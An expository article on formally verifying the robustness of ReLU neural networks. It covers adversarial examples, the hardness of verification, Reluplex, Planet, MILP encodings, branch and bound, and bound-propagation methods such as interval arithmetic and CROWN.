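# Verifying the robustness of neural networks with branch and bound

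## What it means to prove a network robust

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that seeks guarantees about trained neural networks. Given a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property of the output, a verifier tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it fails. Researchers most often compare verifiers on robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the network's decision unchanged. One of the main ways to prove robustness is branch and bound, a method from mathematical optimisation that computes a bound on the whole problem, splits the problem where the bound is too weak, and repeats on the parts. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how that year's winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and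 bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors.

### Networks and adversarial examples

A feed-forward ReLU network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's output hᵢ₋₁ by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector, which gives the pre-activations zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, where h₀ is the input. In every layer but the last, each neuron then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to its pre-activation, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without the ReLUs, the layers would combine into a single linear function, and finding its minimum over a box of inputs would only require checking the signs of its coefficients.

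An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from an ordinary one and that the network nevertheless misclassifies. In image recognition the difference can be too small for a person to see, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out. Their paper made projected gradient descent (PGD) the usual way to look for such inputs, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. PGD starts at a random point in the allowed region and computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, with respect to the input. It then moves every input value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss:

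xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here Π is the projection that moves any value outside the allowed region back to its edge. The attacker repeats the step until the loss levels off and then starts again from another random point.

### What a failed attack leaves open

If PGD finds an adversarial example, the network is not robust around that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the example and seeing the wrong answer. If PGD finds none, an adversarial example may still exist. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images and found that the final losses were closely clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

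Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) found such points when they compared PGD with an exact verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. One of their networks was a small classifier for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, PGD raised the error rate to 39.22% of the test images, but the true figure was 48.98%. PGD therefore missed an existing adversarial example for almost one image in ten. The gap was much narrower, 4.11% against 4.38%, for a second network of the same architecture, which they tested with the changes of up to 0.1 it had been trained to withstand. PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the limit of the allowed change.

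Researchers can also hide counterexamples on purpose. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with a two-part loss. One part made the network misclassify inputs chosen in advance, but only by a small margin, because a large margin made them easier for attacks to find. The other part trained the network to withstand attacks everywhere else. After discarding every case in which a stronger attack still succeeded, they had 206 known counterexamples that the attacks did not find. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of this benchmark in which every property is false. A network trained in the ordinary way may have no such hidden counterexamples, but a user cannot tell from a failed attack alone whether it does.

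### Local robustness as a minimisation

The definition of robustness that verifiers work with is local: it concerns one input x and its surroundings. Let k be the correct class of x and r any rival class. The margin between them is mᵣ(x′) = fₖ(x′) − fᵣ(x′), the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The network is robust at x with perturbation radius ε if

mᵣ(x′) > 0 for every rival class r and every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε in each coordinate j.

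The allowed inputs form a box with x at its centre and sides of length 2ε. For images, Tjeng and colleagues also require that each pixel stay within its valid range. The allowed inputs still form a box, but it can be smaller.

Minimisation turns a statement about infinitely many inputs into a statement about one number. Let m* be the smallest margin anywhere in the box; the network is robust at x exactly when m* > 0. The margin is a difference of two outputs, so a verifier can build the subtraction into the last layer and work with a single-output network, as *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does. A classifier with ten classes requires nine such minimisations per image, one for each rival class.

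Whether a network is robust at a given input point depends on the radius. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a network with 300 ReLU neurons, from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, at five input points and five radii. At the first point, the verifier found counterexamples for radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 and proved robustness for 0.025 and 0.01, which places the largest safe radius between 0.025 and 0.05. At the fifth point, the network was robust at every radius tested, but the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

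A proof of local robustness covers only the inputs inside one box, so to describe a whole classifier, researchers report its verified accuracy. This is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness at a stated radius. Tjeng and colleagues computed it exactly for one MNIST classifier at a radius of 0.1. They found a misclassification or a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for the rest, so the verified accuracy was 95.62%.

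### Proved, violated or unknown

In the yearly competition, an instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier can report that the property holds, return a counterexample, or give no answer because it ran out of time, failed or used too coarse a method. Under the scoring rule that Ladner and colleagues describe, either kind of correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

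The third outcome arises because most verifiers compute a lower bound L ≤ m* rather than m* itself. If L is positive, so is m*, and the network is robust. If L is negative, m* may still be positive or negative, so the verifier has to find a better bound or a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it settles every instance. A verifier can be either one without the other. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Soundness depends on the software as well as the mathematics, since a bug in the code can make a sound method report false proofs. Zhou and colleagues found such bugs in leading verifiers.

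Tjeng and colleagues observe that under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some of the instances. Running the complete verifier for longer can settle more of them, while extra time doesn't help an incomplete verifier that has already computed its one bound.

### Stable and unstable neurons

The bend in the ReLU at zero makes m* hard to compute, but within a small box many neurons' pre-activations never cross zero. Suppose a verifier has shown that a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u for every input in the box. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it always returns 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace its ReLU with a linear function without losing accuracy. If l < 0 < u, the verifier treats the neuron as unstable, although z may never change sign if the bounds are loose.

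Unstable neurons can be a small fraction of a network's neurons. In a convolutional MNIST network with 48,064 ReLU neurons, Tjeng and colleagues counted an average of about 312 unstable ones per image at a radius of 0.1. They also compared two networks that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image for the network with about 121 unstable neurons and 136 seconds for the one with about 546.

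Once we fix the sign of the pre-activation at each of the k unstable neurons, every ReLU becomes linear, so the margin is a linear function of the input. The inputs that produce a given pattern of signs form a region with flat sides. Finding the smallest margin in such a region is a linear program (LP), which computers can solve efficiently. Each neuron has two possible signs, so there are 2^k patterns, and the margin can have up to that many linear pieces. For k = 312, 2^k has 94 digits. The true number of pieces is often lower because some patterns don't occur for any input in the box. For example, three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, although three signs allow eight combinations.

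### An example with two neurons

A network small enough to work out by hand shows all of this, and it will serve again when the methods become more involved. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, which is the box of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). Its margin is

y = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable, and there are four patterns to go through.

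| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Margin in this region | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5, where x1 = 1 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 2.5 | 2.5, everywhere |

The four regions cover the box, so the true minimum is 0.5, which is positive, and the property holds. The margin takes this value along the whole edge x1 = 1, where the two ReLUs add up to 2. Each neuron can reach 2, but only at a different corner from the other, so a bound that treats them separately is too low.

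The example also shows one way an attack can fail. In the last region, which covers a quarter of the box, the margin is constant, so its gradient is zero and a PGD run that starts there never moves. If the constant in the formula were 1.9 instead of 2.5, the margin would fall to −0.1 along the edge x1 = 1, and every run that starts in that quarter would miss those negative values.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

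Going through all the patterns is infeasible with a few hundred unstable neurons, and even a cleverer procedure may not be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. Formally, the problem is to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints while the output satisfies others. For robustness, this means deciding whether a counterexample exists. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose positive answers can be checked quickly. No known algorithm solves every instance of any of them in a time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

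The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three entries that are variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one entry in every clause true. Katz and colleagues translate the formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If q1, q2 and q3 are the values of a clause's entries, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one entry is 1, and 0 when all are 0. The network adds up these results to check whether every clause holds.

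Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accepted the conclusion but found gaps in the argument. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to exclude values between 0 and 1, and the component meant to do this excluded nothing. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the claim that a positive answer is quick to check. The original proof used the input itself as evidence, without showing that it can be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of active and inactive neurons, which can be checked by solving one linear program. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time for networks with at most a fixed number of ReLU neurons. Since a stable neuron is a linear step, the exponential running time comes from the unstable ones.

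Sälzer and Lange showed that verification remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output and, in a separate construction, for networks whose weights and biases take only three values. In their single-layer network for a formula with n variables, the output never exceeds n/2 when every input is between 0 and 1, and it reaches n/2 only at an assignment that satisfies the formula. Subtracting the output from n/2 therefore gives a margin that is positive for all such inputs exactly when the formula has no solution, so verifying robustness as defined above is no easier than the general problem. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether a one-layer, one-output network stays below a threshold is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hardness for statements that no counterexample exists. This holds for any threshold and any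 flat-sided input region with an interior. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds that brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible in how its running time grows with the number of inputs.

All of these statements concern the worst case. Under the usual assumptions, they rule out a method that is fast on every network. They do not show that a particular trained network is hard to verify on a particular small box, because the proofs use networks that encode logical formulas, and training does not aim to produce such networks. Katz and colleagues often found that fixing the signs of about 10% of the ReLUs determined the signs of all the others.

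Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. At a radius of 0.1 and with 20 minutes per image, Tjeng and colleagues left only about 0.01% of the test images undecided for their network of 48,064 ReLUs, but about 16% for another MNIST network with just 500 ReLUs. The two networks had almost the same number of unstable neurons, 312 and 298. But the bounds alone ruled out, on average, nearly seven of the nine rival classes in the large network and none in the small one.

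## The first exact verifiers and the step to branch and bound

Until 2017, exact proofs were limited to neural networks with at most a few dozen neurons. Pulina and Tacchella published one of the earliest methods in 2010, for networks that use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU. Their program replaced each sigmoid with a piecewise linear approximation and passed the result to a general-purpose solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that did not work on the real network, the program refined the approximation and ran the solver again. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, reports that Pulina and Tacchella's networks had six nodes. Katz and colleagues put the limit at 20 hidden nodes, citing a follow-up paper from 2012.

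SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. A ReLU with pre-activation z and output h can be written for such a solver as a choice between two cases: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. A solver that has no other information about ReLUs may have to go through every combination of these cases, and Katz and colleagues report that this happens in practice. Two programs from 2017, Reluplex and Planet, avoid most of these combinations.

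### How Reluplex postpones case splits

Reluplex, the program by Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample. Its constraints describe the network, the allowed inputs and the opposite of the property, so if they have no solution, the property holds. All of them are linear except the ReLUs. The standard algorithm for linear constraints is the simplex method, which keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted range. The method repeatedly moves an out-of-range variable back into range and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. If no adjustment can bring the variable back into range, the constraints have no solution.

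Reluplex extends this tolerance to the ReLUs. Each neuron has separate variables for z and h, and h may temporarily differ from max(0, z). The program first brings all variables into range, then picks a neuron where h still differs from max(0, z) and changes one of its two values. That may push other variables out of range, so the program returns to the first step.

Katz and colleagues work through a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and ask whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with all variables at 0, which is too low for y, so it raises y to 0.5. Since y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, it also raises the first of these to 0.5. That output no longer matches its pre-activation, which is still 0, so Reluplex raises the pre-activation to 0.5 too. This makes x equal to 0.5 and the second pre-activation −0.5, for which a ReLU output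 of 0 is correct. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting on either neuron.

Such repairs can go on forever, so Reluplex counts them for each neuron and, once a neuron's count reaches five, splits the problem into one subproblem with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0. It also derives tighter ranges for the variables, which often settle the signs of other neurons without a split. Reluplex traces contradictions to the splits that caused them, so if a contradiction found after eight nested splits stems from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying convolutional networks, still builds on this procedure.

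To gain speed, Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. Their program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 simplex steps and rebuilt the equations from the original ones if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They point out that this check increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee soundness.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues took their test networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system then under development. The system tells an aircraft either that it is clear of conflict or that it should turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). Its developers had stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. A set of 45 networks takes up less than 3 megabytes.

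Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The developers discretized two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and trained one network for each combination of values. The five outputs are scores for the five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

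General-purpose solvers could answer few questions about these networks. Given eight simple questions and up to four hours for each, two of the four SMT solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, answered three within a second and ran out of time on the rest. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that the system should have. The times below are totals for the networks on which Reluplex finished.

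| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | all proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
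| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in a given region | 1 each | all proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

Of 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved the property for 130, found counterexamples for 36 and left five unfinished. The 166 finished cases took about ten days of computing in total. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory.

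For property 1, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks. The deepest chain of nested splits in each network averaged 47, far below the 300 neurons Reluplex could have split on. Reluplex therefore ruled out most of the 2³⁰⁰ sign patterns without checking each one, but a single proof could still take two days.

### Planet and the triangle relaxation

From the start, Ehlers's program Planet uses a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver to choose the signs of pre-activations one at a time. Before each new choice, a linear program checks whether any input is compatible with the choices so far. If none is, Planet looks for a small set of these choices that already conflict and excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

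The linear program has to say something about the neurons whose signs are still open. For an unstable neuron with l ≤ z ≤ u, Ehlers uses three inequalities:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In a plot of h against z, these constraints enclose a triangle. The ReLU's graph forms two of its sides, and the line joining the graph's end points forms the third. The triangle is a relaxation because it contains every pair (z, h) on the graph along with many that are not on it. If the relaxed constraints have no solution, neither does the original problem.

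Planet first computes l and u by interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions from the previous layer. It then minimises and maximises each neuron's value with a linear program, which gives tighter bounds and therefore smaller triangles.

### One ReLU as a mixed-integer program

A third approach leaves the search to an existing optimisation solver. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), the constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues describe an unstable neuron with a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not:

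h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. In each case the remaining upper limit has no effect, because z lies between l and u. A stable neuron needs no binary variable. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities allow exactly the values of z and h in Ehlers's triangle.

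The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, but the solving time depends heavily on how tight they are. Several earlier MILP verifiers used one number M for both bounds, with −M ≤ z ≤ M. When Tjeng and colleagues used a single M in their own program, the average time per image on an MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds. Their program first computes bounds with interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided, which roughly halved the average time.

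Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes an MNIST network misclassify an image. The ratio is approximate because they took Reluplex's times from another paper. Some of the gain probably comes from the solver, since their verifier used Gurobi and Reluplex builds on GLPK, a free solver. In a separate test, their verifier was ten times slower with GLPK than with Gurobi.

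This speed made it possible, for the first time, to compute the exact accuracy of some MNIST classifiers under attack. The table shows four networks with the same architecture of 4,804 ReLUs, each trained to withstand changes up to the radius in its row.

| Radius | Verified accuracy, best earlier method | Verified accuracy, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% |
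| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% |

The earlier method computed a single bound and could not search, so the difference between the columns comes from images where the network was robust but the bound was too weak to prove it. At a radius of 0.1, though, the solver reached an answer for over 95% of the images without branching on any binary variable.

The paper's abstract also reports results on convolutional and residual networks "with over 100,000 ReLUs". Only one network in the paper is that large, with 107,496 ReLUs. It classifies CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its makers had trained it to keep a computed bound on its worst-case loss low, which tends to make neurons stable. At a radius of 8/255, only about 1,906 of its ReLUs were unstable on average. The verifier proved robustness for 22.40% of the test images and ran out of time on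 0.31%. Even without an attack, the network misclassified 72.93% of the images. The result shows that an exact verifier can handle a network of this size if training has made most of its neurons stable, but it is weak evidence about networks trained only for accuracy.

### One loop behind all of them

These programs came from different research communities, but Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that they do the same thing. All of them are forms of branch and bound, which Land and Doig had introduced in 1960 for optimisation problems with whole-number variables. Applied to the question of whether a margin stays positive, the loop looks like this:

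```
if lower_bound(whole problem) > 0: return "holds"
open ← [whole problem]
while open is not empty:
    P ← pick(open)                     # search rule; removes P from the list
    for each Q in split(P):            # branching rule
        if lower_bound(Q) > 0:         # bounding method
            discard Q
        else if an input tried in Q has margin ≤ 0:
            return "violated", with that input
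        else:
            add Q to open
return "holds"
```

A verifier must specify how it bounds the margin in a subproblem, how it splits, and which subproblem it takes next. Reluplex only checks whether a counterexample can exist, but showing that the relaxed constraints have no solution with a margin of zero or less amounts to finding a positive lower bound. The first three rows of the table describe the existing methods by these three choices. The last row describes BaBSB, a new verifier that Bunel and colleagues built from the parts they thought best.

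| Verifier | Relaxation of an unstable ReLU | What it splits | Next subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u | neurons it has repaired often | no preference |
| Planet | triangle | neurons, in no special order | no preference |
| MILP | triangle | binary variables, as the solver decides | as the solver decides |
| BaBSB | triangle, with l and u recomputed each time | the input box | the one with the lowest bound |

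The two-neuron network from the previous section illustrates the loop. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with a true minimum of 0.5. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so the triangle lets each ReLU output rise to (z + 2)/2. Their sum is then at most x1 + 2, which is 3 at x1 = 1, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. Reluplex's weaker relaxation would let both outputs reach 2 at once and give −1.5. Neither bound proves the property, so the verifier has to split.

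Suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron. Where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 2, so the bound is 0.5 and the verifier can discard this subproblem. Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the bound stays at −0.5, because at (1, 1) the triangle still allows the second ReLU an output of 1 when its true output is 0. Splitting this part on the second neuron gives two subproblems, each with a bound of 0.5, which completes the proof. The verifier solved five linear programs and ended with three subproblems, rather than one for each of the four sign patterns.

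The loop always ends if it splits on neurons. Each split fixes the sign of one more unstable neuron, so after at most k splits in a row, the signs of all k unstable neurons are fixed. The relaxation is then exact, and the linear program returns the smallest margin in the subproblem and an input that attains it. If the margin is positive, the verifier discards the subproblem; otherwise, the input is a counterexample. If no input fits the chosen signs, the linear program has no solution, and the verifier discards the subproblem too. Splitting on neurons therefore yields a complete verifier, as *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes. The guarantee is weak in practice, since the loop may visit up to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems.

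### What the comparison found

Bunel and colleagues ran the verifiers on 188 ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of two hours per property on a single processor core. Reluplex was the best of the existing methods and settled 79.26% of them. BaBSB settled 98.40% within one hour and reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. On an easier set of 500 properties of a small network that predicts vehicle collisions, most methods settled all of them in about ten seconds.

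Reluplex and Planet ran with GLPK in this comparison, while the other methods used Gurobi, which may be faster. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) warn readers to take this into account in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, an extended version of the study. One variant splits on neurons and uses the same triangle relaxation as Planet. They attribute its lead over Planet to recomputed bounds, but the different solver may also have contributed. Two of their own methods provide firmer evidence, because both used Gurobi and differed only in how they chose which side of the input box to cut. BaBSB, which made the better choice, needed about a tenth as many subproblems.

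### A linear program for every bound

BaBSB succeeded on ACAS Xu by spending more time on each subproblem to compute tighter bounds, which left far fewer subproblems to visit. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu properties, it needed an average of 1.81 seconds per subproblem, against 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet. Most of this time goes to recomputing l and u. This takes one linear program to minimise each pre-activation and another to maximise it, so a network of 300 neurons can require 600 linear programs per subproblem.

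Bunel and colleagues considered such recomputation infeasible on larger networks. For image classifiers, they designed another verifier, BaBSR, which splits on neurons and estimates l and u with formulas that take little compute. As *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes, BaBSR still solves one linear program in each subproblem to bound the margin, and evaluates the network at the solution to check whether it is a counterexample.

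Solving even one linear program per subproblem was slow. Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSR on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, the same architecture that Tjeng and colleagues had verified mostly without branching at a radius of 0.1. Bunel and colleagues chose larger radii, from 0.14 to 0.175, where branching mattered, and each linear program took more than two seconds. They built a smaller network with 1,226 ReLUs so that they could study branching at all, and there a linear program took 0.17 seconds. The larger network had about four times as many ReLUs, but its linear programs took about twelve times as long. At that speed, the one-hour limit per property left time for fewer than 1,800 subproblems, while a search tree that splits on just ten neurons in every branch contains 2,047.

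## Computing bounds on a network's output

A linear program can take seconds to bound the margin of a network with a few thousand ReLUs, and branch and bound needs a bound for every subproblem. Several other methods compute bounds with little more than matrix multiplications. They are all sound, and the tightness of their bounds depends largely on how much information each method keeps about the relationships between neurons.

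### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method works forward from the input and computes a separate interval for each neuron. Planet already used it for its first estimates of l and u. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

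μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The layer's pre-activations then lie between l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. Since the ReLU never decreases, its outputs lie between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), and these intervals go into the next layer. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections has the margin y = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1, so each pre-activation has midpoint 0 and half-width 2. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, so it has midpoint 1 and half-width 1. After the last layer, the margin has midpoint 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2. The lower bound is therefore −1.5, although the true minimum is 0.5.

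Both pre-activation intervals are exact, and the error arises when the method combines them. Together they form a square with sides of length 4 in the plane of the two pre-activations. The pairs that real inputs produce fill only a diamond with half the square's area, because the two pre-activations add up to 2·x1, which is at most 2. The bound of −1.5 comes from the corner of the square where both equal 2, which no input reaches. The same loss occurs without any ReLU. The sum of the two pre-activations lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4.

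This happens at every layer of a deep network. The half-widths add up and cannot cancel, because |W| has no negative entries. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, although training can produce networks for which they are tight.

A verifier should build the subtraction of two scores into the last layer, because bounding the scores separately can make the bound on their difference too loose. Suppose the correct class has the score h + 1 and the rival has the score h, with h between 0 and 2. Separate intervals for the scores allow a margin as low as 1 − 2 = −1. In the merged layer, h cancels and the margin is 1 for every input.

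### The triangle relaxation as a linear program

A linear program avoids this loss because it contains the equations that connect the layers. For each unstable neuron, it uses Ehlers's triangle, the region between the ReLU's graph and the line h = u(z − l)/(u − l).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that this is the best convex relaxation of a single ReLU: no smaller convex set contains the whole graph between l and u. The complete program is then:

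```
minimise    the margin
subject to  h₀ lies in the input box
            zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ        for every layer i
            h = z or h = 0          for every stable neuron
            the triangle            for every unstable neuron
```

In the two-neuron network, the solver must use the same pair (x1, x2) for both neurons, so it cannot set both pre-activations to 2. The minimum it finds is −0.5, as the previous section showed. The remaining error comes from the triangles. At the point (1, 0), for example, both pre-activations are 1, and the triangles allow each ReLU output to rise to 1.5.

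The linear program has about as many variables as the network has neurons. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) considered standard solvers impractical for programs of this size. Computing l and u with linear programs as well, as BaBSB does, gives the tightest values that the relaxation allows. Salman and colleagues did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and their experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. According to Wang and colleagues, verifiers usually compute l and u with a faster method and solve a linear program only for the margin.

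### CROWN and the backward pass

Linear bound propagation needs no solver at all. Its standard form is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. A single line through the origin replaces the two lower sides, and it stays below the ReLU for any slope α between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that minimizes the area between this line and the ReLU, which is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2. A slope of 0 or 1 always achieves the minimum, so CROWN uses α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise.

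To find a lower bound on the margin, the verifier starts at the output and works backward:

1. It writes the margin as a linear function of the outputs h of the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each h with a line in z. If h has a positive coefficient, a smaller h lowers the margin, so the verifier uses the lower line. If the coefficient is negative, it uses the upper line. For a stable neuron, it inserts z or 0.
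3. It replaces each z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collects the terms.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain. The result has the form: margin ≥ a·x + c.
5. It minimises this function over the box. Each input can move by up to ε from its central value, independently of the others, so the minimum is a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), where x₀ is the centre.

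In the two-neuron network, both ReLU outputs have the coefficient −1, so the verifier uses the upper line (z + 2)/2 for each:

y ≥ 2.5 − (z1 + 2)/2 − (z2 + 2)/2 = 0.5 − z1/2 − z2/2.

Substituting z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 turns the right-hand side into 0.5 − x1, which has a minimum of −0.5 over the box, at x1 = 1. This bound is tighter than the −1.5 obtained with intervals because x2 cancels. The verifier would also have got −1.5 if it had stopped one step earlier and inserted the largest values of z1 and z2.

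CROWN matches the linear program here because the margin depends on the ReLU outputs only through their upper limits, which are the same in both relaxations. In general, CROWN's bound is no higher than the linear program's with the same l and u, because the region between CROWN's two lines contains the whole triangle and more.

The procedure works for any activation function that fits between two lines. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to three smooth functions (sigmoid, tanh and arctan), using tangents and chords as the lines. This took about 20% more time than for ReLU networks.

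### Intermediate-layer bounds

The verifier must compute the bounds l and u for a neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines. Computing these intermediate-layer bounds takes up most of the computation. For the first hidden layer, they follow directly from the input box. For the second, the verifier treats each pre-activation as if it were the network's output and runs the backward pass twice, once for the minimum and once for the maximum. It then uses the results to draw the second layer's lines and repeats the process for each later layer.

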